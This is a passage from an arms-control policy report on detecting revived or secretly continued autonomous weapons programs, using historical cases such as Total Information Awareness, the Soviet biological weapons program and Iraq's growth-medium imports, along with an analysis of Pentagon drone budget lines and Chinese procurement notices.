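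Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* reports that the Pentagon quickly found another supplier, signing a deal with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use". CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's national security chief, who argued that the deal still kept its models out of weapons because the Pentagon could reach them only through the cloud and an autonomous weapon has to run its software on board. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because a cloud model could still help engineers write the software that a drone carries.

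Neither company's decision ended a known weapons program. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude, Anthropic's model, or any other leading AI model inside autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also has other sources of drone software. Shield AI, for instance, is adapting its Hivemind piloting software for LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone. A refusal would substantially delay a program only if no competitor could supply what the company withheld.

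### What the known cases leave out

None of the five American programs ended in a renunciation. LOCAAS comes closest to a decision on principle, but Work describes a worry about mistakes, which a data link could have reduced. The other programs ran into trouble with cost, performance or bureaucratic politics. The five cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a state had promised other states to stop. Such a state would have more to lose by restarting, and also more reason to hide that it had done so.

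A cancellation can be a sign of growing interest. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* reports that the American armed services cancelled many long-running programs "en masse" as they came to prefer commercial drones that were cheaper and available sooner. Counting those cancellations as steps towards restraint would have been a serious mistake.

The sample is also biased, because programs with successors attract more attention than those that simply disappear. Tacit Rainbow, an American missile designed to loiter in search of radars, was cancelled during development and has no equally clear successor. If the sample included every small laboratory project that governments have dropped, the share that came back would probably be much lower than the table suggests.

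Secret revivals, on the other hand, are missing from the table because nobody outside knows about them. Suppose that governments had secretly revived five programs, and that outsiders had a 20% chance of discovering each. The chance that they would have discovered none is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

No secret revivals are known, but several may have occurred. It is fair to conclude that American programs often return openly when nothing forbids it, but not that governments in general revive programs openly.

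Shared technology can also make unrelated programs look like one. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, drawing on their work on Mars rovers, built a system of cameras and software that let Navy boats recognize other ships. The Navy wanted it to defend against suicide attacks like the one on the USS Cole in 2000. After a successful test in 2014, a Pentagon office redirected it towards attack. The Center for Public Integrity reported that by 2019 the Marine Corps was using the system in armed boats and other offices were adapting it for flying drones and land vehicles. If the Navy had cancelled its boats in 2015, someone who found the same code in an Army vehicle could easily have mistaken it for a secret revival, when several offices had simply wanted the same useful software.

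### A test for calling something a revival

A monitor needs a stricter standard than resemblance. It would be reasonable to call new work a revival if it meets three conditions:

- It is meant to do what made the old program worth watching. For an autonomous weapon, that means identifying, selecting and engaging targets without a human, and not merely flying or driving without one.
- Something specific passed from the old program to the new one, such as a team, a body of code, a contract or a stock of hardware, and there is evidence of the transfer.
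- Someone began new development or placed new orders after the old program ended. Finishing old orders is not enough.

The DAWG counts as a revival of Replicator's drone program because the Pentagon itself described the transfer, and the larger attack drones are in addition to the thousands of drones already on contract in mid-2025. It is less certain that the DAWG revived an autonomous weapons program, because the Pentagon has not disclosed enough about what the drones can do. The planned command might later count as a revival too, if it takes over the DAWG's staff or contracts.

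The Army's Loitering Attack Missile meets the transfer condition and, in at least one of its modes, the function condition. But the Army was already developing it while LOCAAS was still running, so it is more accurate to say that the technology moved than that a cancelled program came back. The X-47B does not qualify as a revival because it could not attack anything. Today's Air Force combat drones do not qualify unless someone shows both that they can select targets by themselves and that they inherited something from the program that ended in 2006. Germany's new loitering munitions do not qualify because no transfer from Taifun is known.

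Under this test, a government that dismissed the old team, destroyed the code and started again with a new company would not have revived the program. That loophole is acceptable for finding out what happened to a particular program, but not for judging whether a state has kept a promise not to develop autonomous weapons, because a weapon built from scratch would also break that promise. To judge compliance, a monitor should ignore where the work came from and assess only what the new weapon can do.

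## How states continued forbidden or cancelled work in secret

Nobody has publicly documented a secret revival of an autonomous weapons program, so the best evidence on how governments hide such work comes from other fields. Four well-documented cases involve American data-mining software, Soviet germ weapons, and nuclear research in Sweden and Iran. In each, officials continued work that a legislature or a treaty had apparently ruled out. The Soviet Union plainly broke a promise, but the Americans and the Swedes could argue that they had stayed within the rules.

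### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a DARPA research program to build software that would search huge numbers of government and private records, such as visa applications, airline bookings and credit card purchases, for signs that terrorists were planning an attack. Although TIA was not a weapon, it resembles autonomy software in a way that nuclear and germ weapons do not, because it was mostly code that a few contractors could keep writing for any office that paid them.

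In September 2003, after an outcry over privacy, Congress cut off money for the Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA) program and closed the office that ran it. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, said "The lights are out," according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). The ban, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), covers the program's components and "any successor program", whichever federal department paid for it. But the same section exempts certain software tools for foreign counterterrorism intelligence, described in a classified annex. Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, quotes a magazine report in which people who had seen the annex said it preserved money for TIA's components if they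 moved to other agencies.

Congress had therefore secretly funded much of a program it had publicly banned. The continued work was probably legal, and its managers had to deceive everyone except the legislators who had negotiated the annex.

Two major components of Total Information Awareness (TIA) moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a small office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy service. According to National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), the prototype that tied TIA's tools together was renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II, software to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail". Work often continued under the same contracts. An executive at the firm building the prototype emailed subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them continue much of their earlier work, and another employee reminded colleagues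 to refer to TIA as terminated.

This meets the test for a revival. The software had the same purpose, contracts passed from one office to the other, and the new sponsor placed at least one new order, a $3.7 million Topsail contract in October 2005. The privacy research was apparently dropped in the move. *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* describes tools that would have hidden people's identities from agents until the agents found concrete evidence of terrorism. A revived weapons program could lose its safeguards in the same way.

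Outsiders learned that some projects had survived the ban long before they learned which ones. Secrecy News (2003) pointed out within days of the vote that the ban left intelligence agencies free to do similar work. Five months after the vote, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that some projects had moved to intelligence offices, but congressional officials would not say which. The details came out only in February 2006, almost two and a half years after the vote. Two officials gave Newsweek the name Topsail, as *TIA Reboots* (2006) noted, and two weeks later National Journal published the remaining details from documents it had obtained.

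Even Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had trouble getting an answer. He asked intelligence chiefs at a hearing that month whether the projects were continuing elsewhere. According to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, two said they did not know, and a third offered to answer in closed session.

A Pentagon document described Basketball in exactly the same words as the 2002 contract for the TIA prototype. Comparing these public records might have exposed the program earlier, but hardly anyone would have thought to do so without knowing the new name. Once insiders revealed the name, a reporter could check their account against government documents.

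### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union had already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed it in April 1972. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a secret 1971 decree that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organization. The defence ministry had five laboratories of its own. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked on the weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the agriculture and health ministries. A second decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so real civilian laboratories helped conceal the weapons work.

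Soviet officials classified their biological weapons program even more highly than nuclear weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners and analysts about strategy. Zilinskas reports that the word "biological" does not appear in the two resulting volumes, although one of the program's scientists had already defected.

The KGB also gave the scientists a reason to continue by telling them that the United States was still developing germ weapons. But President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969 and let foreign reporters watch the destruction of its stocks. Soviet officials who visited a former American weapons site in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged such distrust in the late 1960s by running a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine program, according to the Federation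 of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. If a state has bluffed about a weapon, its rivals may not believe it when it does stop.

The first serious public clue came in the spring of 1979, when an accident at a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Investigators could not show until the early 1990s that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The American government had reported Soviet violations to Congress in January 1984 (US State Department, 2025), but it did not know how large the program was.

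It took insiders to expose the biological weapons program that the Soviet Union ran in secret after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Leningrad institute within the program's Biopreparat agency, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

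### Inspections that settled little

British and American inspectors knew from Pasechnik where to look, but they still could not establish whether the work had stopped. The two sides negotiated at length over access before the first visits in January 1991, and the delay gave the Soviet side time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the inspectors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said that milling machines capable of grinding dried germs into a fine powder were for grinding salt.

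In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to non-military sites. Inspectors found hardened factory buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for filling weapons. But they could visit only four sites in a round, and Russian officials defined some sites so narrowly that the inspectors could not fully explore suspicious buildings next door. Russia also demanded visits in return. The drug maker Pfizer, worried about its commercial secrets, let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The inspectors never entered the Russian military laboratories, and by 1996 the process had effectively ended.

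Software inspectors would probably do worse, because a programming team has no test chambers or industrial machinery to explain away.

The State Department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. It cites secrecy, incomplete declarations and costly renovations at an institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viral weapons. These would fit an offensive program, but a state could also renovate such a laboratory for legal defensive research. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious and called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Without access to the military sites, outsiders can conclude little more from public evidence.

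### Research that counts as defence

The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention makes such ambiguity hard to avoid. It bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A military laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. As openDemocracy points out, secret military research on such agents proves nothing by itself. The State Department admits that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted work from prohibited work.

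The United States has used the same latitude. In 2001 American reporters revealed that government agencies had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and used commercially available equipment to build a small plant for producing germs. Officials said they were learning what an enemy could do. That may well have been true, but they would probably not have accepted the same explanation from Iran.

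Sweden interpreted defence very broadly in its nuclear research. In 1958 its defence research institute proposed two programs, one to prepare for building a bomb and the other for protection against nuclear attack. The governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, and the government and parliament funded only the protection program. The institute's scientists went on to study bomb designs and the properties of plutonium as "protection research". The institute could reasonably argue that they needed to know how a bomb worked to calculate its effects. Ministers had little reason to draw a sharp line between protection and weapons research, because they wanted to keep the option of building a bomb later.

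By the mid-1960s Sweden had much of the knowledge it would have needed to build a nuclear bomb. It signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the weapons-related research ended in 1972. In 1985 the technology magazine Ny Teknik reported that researchers had continued working on a bomb in defiance of parliament. A government inquiry concluded in 1987 that the researchers' institute had essentially kept to its instructions. Those instructions were so broad that both accounts are defensible.

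The Swedish government never hid that it was paying for protection research, but most of the public did not learn how far the research had gone until 27 years after the 1958 decision. The Soviet program was hidden for less time, even though Sweden had a free press. The exposure came thirteen years too late for anyone to act on it. Sweden gave up its nuclear option for political and military reasons, not because the research was exposed.

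### Iran after 2003

Iran had made a clearer promise than Sweden, since it renounced nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. But from the late 1990s its defence establishment worked on a nuclear warhead under the Amad Plan. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Natanz. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits the group with exposing the warhead work as well, but details of that work came later. They came largely from foreign intelligence services, which passed them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites.

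Iran's leaders halted the Amad Plan in late 2003, when inspectors were already asking about Natanz and American troops had just occupied Iraq. The IAEA reported in 2011 that staff had stayed on to record their results and that workers had cleaned or cleared out the old workplaces. It also reported that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the plan, moved to a new section that also reported to the defence ministry, then to a university linked to the ministry, and then to the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research.

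In its final assessment in 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and that some relevant activities had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Fakhrizadeh's organizations may have been preserving the option of building a bomb, much as the Swedish institute had done. The findings do not show that Iran went on building one under another name.

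Israeli agents took a large archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Israel says the documents show that Iranian officials deliberately split the remaining work into an open part, with a scientific explanation, and a secret part. Israel chose which documents to publish, and it was campaigning against the nuclear agreement with Iran at the time. But inspectors later found traces of uranium at undeclared sites linked to the old program, which makes the archive more credible.

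Outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear work than they did in 2015. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back in. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, reports that the agency cannot verify what has become of Iran's near weapons-grade uranium. Since the bombing, the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant.

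The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant shortly before the bombing, and inspectors cancelled their first visit because the strikes began that day. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that inspectors do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

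The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. Its refusal is poor evidence of a weapons program, as Saddam Hussein's obstruction was in the 1990s. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, apparently hoping that insiders will reveal what inspectors cannot see.

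### What insiders can and cannot reveal

Insiders can explain what the work is for. A scientist at Pasechnik's institute knew that the milling machines were not for salt, while a visitor could only suspect it. A programmer might know that a drone's approval step is temporary, which an inspector could not learn from the code.

But monitors cannot control when someone defects, and defectors sometimes lie, as one did about Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories before the 2003 war. Insiders may also know only part of the truth. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about top-level decisions. An engineer who trains software to recognize tanks may mistakenly believe that a person will approve every attack.

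The number of people involved also matters. Suppose that each of n people has a chance p of revealing the program in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each person has a one in a thousand chance per year of exposing a secret program, a team of twenty has about a 6% chance of exposure over three years. For 2,000 people, the chance is above 99%. The real chance per person varies enormously. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and went seventeen years before its first major defection, because its staff could not easily leave the country and faced severe punishment for talking. Leaks are therefore more likely to expose a large program in a democracy than a small one in a dictatorship.

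People also need a reason to reveal secret work. Someone who discovers that a ministry is violating a treaty may feel obliged to report it, but if no treaty forbids the work, that person would be risking a career, and perhaps prison, to reveal something legal. A clear ban on developing autonomous weapons would probably produce more leaks than the present rules, even without inspectors.

### What would work for autonomy software

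Renaming a cancelled program would conceal continued work on autonomy software at least as well as it did for TIA. A ministry could move twenty programmers into an office for "navigation" or "decision support" and keep their contracts running. It could also divide the work, as Iran did, so that only the few people who assembled the parts saw the whole system.

States could pass off work on autonomous weapons as defensive research even more easily than work on biological weapons. An institute that designs decoys against enemy drones has a good reason to build targeting software like the enemy's and see what fools it. Inspectors can ask whether a laboratory is growing more germs than it needs for vaccine tests, but they can't judge software by its quantity, because a ministry can install a single research copy on ten thousand drones. Any rule that lets states keep a "minimum quantity" of prohibited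 systems for research would therefore limit how many drones they keep but would not restrict the software.

A secret autonomous weapons program could easily arrange civilian cover but would need it less than the Soviet biological weapons program did. The Soviet Union needed cover because fermenters and test chambers are conspicuous. Programmers can work in an ordinary office, where an accident would not kill people downwind. Companies that make software for farm or delivery drones could do some of the work without knowing its purpose, although their staff might object if they found out.

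These methods would not hide a force preparing to use the software on a large scale. Germany secretly trained some pilots after the First World War, but a small school is much easier to conceal than an air force. Before an army could rely on autonomous drones, crews would have to practise setting search areas and targets, commanders would have to learn how to keep the drones away from their own troops, and technicians would have to install and test the software across the fleet. Thousands of people might then know about a project that had involved only twenty. The army might also have to buy more drones. Similarly, Russia had to flight-test its banned 9M729 missile to develop it.

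An army that already had the drones could put off most of this until a war was close. That would give others months less in which to discover it, but its troops would go into battle with weapons they had never practised with, which might attack their own side. A government that expected to win without the drones probably would not take that risk, though one that feared defeat might.

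## What budgets and procurement records reveal

An army has to pay to train with thousands of drones or to buy more of them. In a country with a public defence budget, some of that spending appears in published documents, often before the drones are built.

### Following a program from line to line

The Pentagon gives each research program a code and lists the codes every year in a table known as the R-1, which shows the previous year's spending, the current year's funding and the next year's request. The code for the DAWG, the group that took over Replicator, is 0604539D8Z. The first two digits stand for research and development, the next two usually give the stage of the work (here, prototypes), and the characters at the end identify the organization that holds the money.

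An analyst looking for a revived program can start with a budget line that no longer shows funding. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), for example, lists $23.1 million for the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve in fiscal 2025 and nothing after that. A blank entry doesn't show whether the work ended or moved. Funding may even have continued out of public view, as it did in 2003, when Congress kept funding parts of Total Information Awareness through a classified annex. The analyst therefore has to look for new or fast-growing lines nearby and compare their descriptions with that of the old line.

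Budget and procurement records would have worked well for monitoring the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program, which the Pentagon ended in 2006. The fiscal 2007 budget had no money for the joint program, but it gave the Navy about $239 million under the code 0604402N, whose title still referred to an unmanned combat air vehicle. The justification text, a few pages explaining each line to Congress, described the new purpose as showing that a stealthy, tailless aircraft could operate from a carrier. In August 2007 the Pentagon's daily list of contracts included $635.8 million for Northrop Grumman, which had been designing the X-47B for the joint program. Navy press releases then began quoting a "Navy UCAS program manager", a job title that linked the new office to the joint program's acronym, J-UCAS.

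An outsider who read the budget when it came out in February 2006 could have learned that part of the work was continuing, which service was responsible for it and what it was for. The text also suggested, correctly, that the combat mission had been dropped, but nobody was trying to hide any of this.

The Pentagon can also move money after Congress has approved it. It starts each year with a baseline, such as the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), and sends Congress quarterly reports of changes to its research and procurement lines. Under the fiscal 2026 rules, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, it generally needs prior approval to move more than $15 million or 20% of a line, whichever is less.

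A software team of twenty programmers, at $300,000 each per year including offices and computers, would cost $6 million. That is well under that limit, so the Pentagon could take the money from a large budget line without asking Congress. If the programmers were already paid from that line, the Pentagon would not have to move any money.

### The DAWG's $54.6 billion request

Replicator is harder to trace than the combat drones because it had no budget line of its own. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it in fiscal 2025, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, but the DAWG's row in the R-1 has no figure for that year, so the work looks as if it began in 2026. An analyst who searched the lines of US Special Operations Command, which the DAWG belongs to, would also have missed the group's funding, because the Pentagon lists it under the Secretary of Defense.

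The DAWG had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion, or 242 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The 2026 money also seems to have come from a reconciliation law, passed in 2025, because the column totals in the R-1 add up only if it did.

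According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department was using reconciliation because it suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology, and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money. The DAWG would have up to five years to spend it. Spread evenly over five years, the request would come to about $11 billion a year, which is far below the $55 billion headline figure but still almost fifty times the 2026 figure.

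News reports gave several different totals for the same plan, mostly because they counted different things.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | The DAWG's ordinary budget request for fiscal 2027 |
| $53.6 billion | The part that depended on reconciliation, which the Pentagon also calls "Drone Dominance" |
| $54.6 billion, often rounded to $55 billion | Both parts together |
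| $75 billion | Drones and defences against drones across the whole department |

DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, used the $75 billion figure. Spending on defences against drones is especially easy to miscount because it appears in more than one place. The DAWG's request included $14.4 billion for these defences, and the task force that had taken over Replicator's counter-drone work had a separate research line of $580 million.

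### What the money would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives the most detailed public breakdown of the $53.6 billion, dividing it into five categories. The largest is $16.9 billion, less than a third of the total, for buying uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, at sea and underwater. Defences against drones come next, followed by $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for people and training.

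The overview doesn't include the names of any of these drones or the number the Pentagon wanted, and it refers readers to classified material for more. Elsewhere it lists five fireboats for $273 million and ten Marine Corps missiles for $15 million.

One reason for the difference is that the Pentagon put the whole DAWG request under research. An ordinary procurement book, such as the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026), has an exhibit for each purchase with room for quantities and unit costs. Research lines usually have no such exhibit. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure for the Joint Staff, told reporters that "you can buy items with research and development", though typically not in large lots of one thing. An analyst who assumed research money paid only for research would have missed a very large purchase.

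The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is the part most relevant to monitoring autonomous weapons. It would pay for software that lets drones work together, and for "intent-based tasking", in which an operator states a goal and the machines work out how to achieve it. The description does not show whether the operator would have to approve each strike.

Some related research is funded outside the DAWG's budget line. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* describes two DARPA projects that may supply ideas to the group. One aims to let robots form teams and carry out missions by coordinating directly with one another. If Congress closed the DAWG's budget line, much of the knowledge needed for a revival would still be in projects like these.

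### How much of the increase is new

A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight and covers "all unmanned efforts". If the DAWG had simply absorbed money from older programs, the increase would be a poor measure of how fast the work was growing.

But consolidation can explain only a minority of the increase. In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. Even if the DAWG had absorbed all of this money, that would explain only about 30% of the increase. A September 2026 Congressional Research Service report still shows separate requests, totalling about $5.8 billion, for five groups of large drones, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25 tanker, so the DAWG did not absorb all of it.

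The transfer most likely came from the line next to the DAWG's in the R-1, for common development of unmanned systems, which falls from $1,012 million to $37 million. Even if all of that drop went to the DAWG, it would explain less than 2% of the rise. The drop may not be a transfer, because $1 billion of the 2026 money was a one-time sum from the reconciliation law. The Pentagon has not published a table of which old lines the new one replaces, so the exact amount transferred can't be calculated.

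Even Congress's own Congressional Research Service sometimes fails at this kind of matching. It left a $13.5 billion program of defences against hypersonic missiles out of its tables because it could not identify all the budget lines that funded it. The Pentagon also failed its ninth audit in 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Its budget is therefore better evidence of its intentions than of its actual spending.

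### What Congress did with the request

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the reconciliation bill nor an ordinary defence appropriation for fiscal 2027. In June, two senior Republican senators doubted that the Senate would pass the reconciliation bill. Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a reconciliation bill as large as the White House wanted, $350 billion for all defence purposes, was "not going to happen".

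The ordinary bills would provide much less. The House Appropriations Committee proposed the $1 billion that the Pentagon had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a draft bill from November, lists an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, spread across the military services. If this becomes law, analysts will have to look for the group's work in Army, Navy and Air Force budget lines as well as its own.

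The government is operating under a stopgap funding law that lasts until 11 December 2026, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) shows. Stopgap laws do not extend programs funded through reconciliation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The DAWG may therefore be relying mostly on what remains of its 2026 money.

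A monitor who reported in April that American spending on autonomous warfare had risen 242-fold would have been badly wrong by December. A budget request is still good evidence of intention, which seems firm here. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that without the reconciliation bill the department would consider cutting expensive traditional weapons to protect its drones. If it does, the evidence will be in transfers from other budget lines.

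Reconciliation would also have made the money harder to follow. In a separate account of the 2027 request, the Congressional Research Service says the 2025 law lacked the usual statement linking each provision to a budget line. The Senate committee says the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's money almost a year after it passed. An analyst watching for contracts in the first year would have missed much of the spending.

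### A film company and a secret navy

Spending can expose a program even when the government leaves it out of the budget. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines. From 1923, a naval captain, Walter Lohmann, managed a secret fund for forbidden work, with money that came partly from emergency funds dating from the French occupation of the Ruhr. He put some of it into a Dutch firm where German engineers designed submarines for foreign customers, and some into fast motorboats and seaplanes.

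Lohmann also invested in ordinary businesses, partly for cover and partly to make a profit. One was Phoebus, a large Berlin film company. When Phoebus got into financial trouble in 1927, Kurt Wenkel, a business journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, found out that the navy had been supporting it. He was investigating why a film company had received so much government money, not looking for submarines. The scandal led the defence minister, Otto Gessler, to resign in January 1928 and contributed to the departure of the navy's chief later that year.

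Allied military inspectors left Germany in early 1927. A few months later, a reporter with no right to enter a shipyard uncovered the fund by following the money. Today, a similar discovery might come from a drone start-up's bankruptcy papers showing that a defence ministry had guaranteed its loans.

But the exposure did not end the rearmament. The government kept most of the military projects out of the public debate, and the cabinet continued the secret spending under closer supervision. The submarine designers in the Netherlands kept working, and Germany used their experience when it began building submarines openly in 1935. Wenkel's discovery also depended on Lohmann's bad investments. If Lohmann had kept to submarines and motorboats, Wenkel would have found nothing in a film company's accounts.

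### Reading Chinese procurement notices

China announces a total defence budget every March but publishes nothing like the R-1. However, its military advertises some purchases to companies, and researchers have used these notices as a partial substitute.

*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 66,207 Chinese military procurement records from April to November 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about half a percent of the total. Some were for software to analyse intelligence, predict when machines would need repairs, and help autonomous vehicles navigate and recognize targets. The report's estimate, necessarily rough, was that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

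In a second CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. They found 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were not traditional defence suppliers, and many were young private companies. A monitor who watched only the big state arms makers would therefore miss many of the firms that could take over a cancelled program.

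The first study found about 43 contracts a month and the second about 119. The difference is not a reliable measure of growth, because the two studies used different records and selection methods. Following one supplier or military unit over time is more useful. For example, if an institute stopped ordering software for recognizing tanks and a neighbouring institute then ordered it from the same company, an analyst would have a specific lead.

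Like the Pentagon's budget lines, the notices don't show whether a person or software decides to attack. A tender for "automatic target recognition" shows only that a unit wants software to find targets. The Chinese military also does not have to advertise its most sensitive purchases, so the absence of a notice is weak evidence that it bought nothing.

China can also withdraw procurement records from public view. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources, including CSET's work on how the military obtained AI chips, had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to several databases. CSET still obtained the 2023 and 2024 notices, so the restrictions were incomplete. But a government that knows foreigners read its tenders can move the revealing ones elsewhere, and researchers may then mistake a change in publication for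 a change in spending. American budget documents are harder to withdraw because Congress needs them to decide what to fund.

### What governments report to the UN

Since the early 1980s the UN has asked every government to report its military spending each year, but reporting is voluntary. Participation peaked at just over 80 states in the early 2000s, and in recent years it has usually been a third of UN members or fewer. A missing report, like a missing declaration on biological weapons, is therefore hardly suspicious.

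Even if every state submitted a report, the reports would not reveal a revived program. The standard form separates research from procurement and has rows for categories such as aircraft, missiles and ships, but none for drones or software. A government can also use a shorter form or give a single total. If Congress approved the $54.6 billion request, it would show up as a large increase in research spending, but the pay of twenty programmers would be too small to change the rounded figures.

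### A more useful report

States could make budget tracking more effective without disclosing how their weapons work. Each year they could publish a table with one row for every program to develop or buy weapons that find targets by software. Four additions to the usual figures would help most:

- The codes of the lines that a program replaced and the lines that replaced it, which the government would keep in the table for five years after the program ended.
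- The number of weapons bought, including those bought with research money.
- Whether any version has a mode in which it can select and attack a target without a person's approval, and how many weapons have that mode.
- One total for classified work in the same field.

In the American case, the first addition would have connected Replicator's $500 million to the DAWG and shown how much of the 2027 request was consolidation. The Pentagon should already have much of the information for the third addition from the senior reviews under its own directive. A rival would learn from it how many weapons had an autonomous mode, which is sensitive, but not what their sensors could recognize or how to jam them.

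Governments would probably object most to disclosing the classified total. The United States has published a total for its national intelligence budget since 2007 while keeping nearly all the details secret, so disclosing such a total is at least possible. A state could still lie about the total or fund a small team from a budget line it left out of the table.

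## What trade and component data reveal

A government can leave a foreign purchase out of its own budget, but the seller has a record of it. UN inspectors used sellers' records against Iraq in 1995, and this is still the most successful use of trade data for monitoring.

### The missing growth medium in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up any biological weapons. Iraq said it had only ever had ten people doing basic research. The inspectors doubted this, and one of the things they examined was growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections, while a factory making anthrax for weapons needs tons.

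Iraq imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium in 1988, according to inspectors' figures that the UN (1995) published that April. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted about two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

To make a material balance, inspectors compare what a state acquired with what it can account for:

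unexplained amount = imports + domestic production − legitimate use − remaining stock

Iraq still had about 22 of the 39 tons in storage, which left 17 tons to explain. Five years of hospital use could explain at most one ton (5 × 0.2 tons), and even that is generous, because the health ministry was buying its own medium separately.

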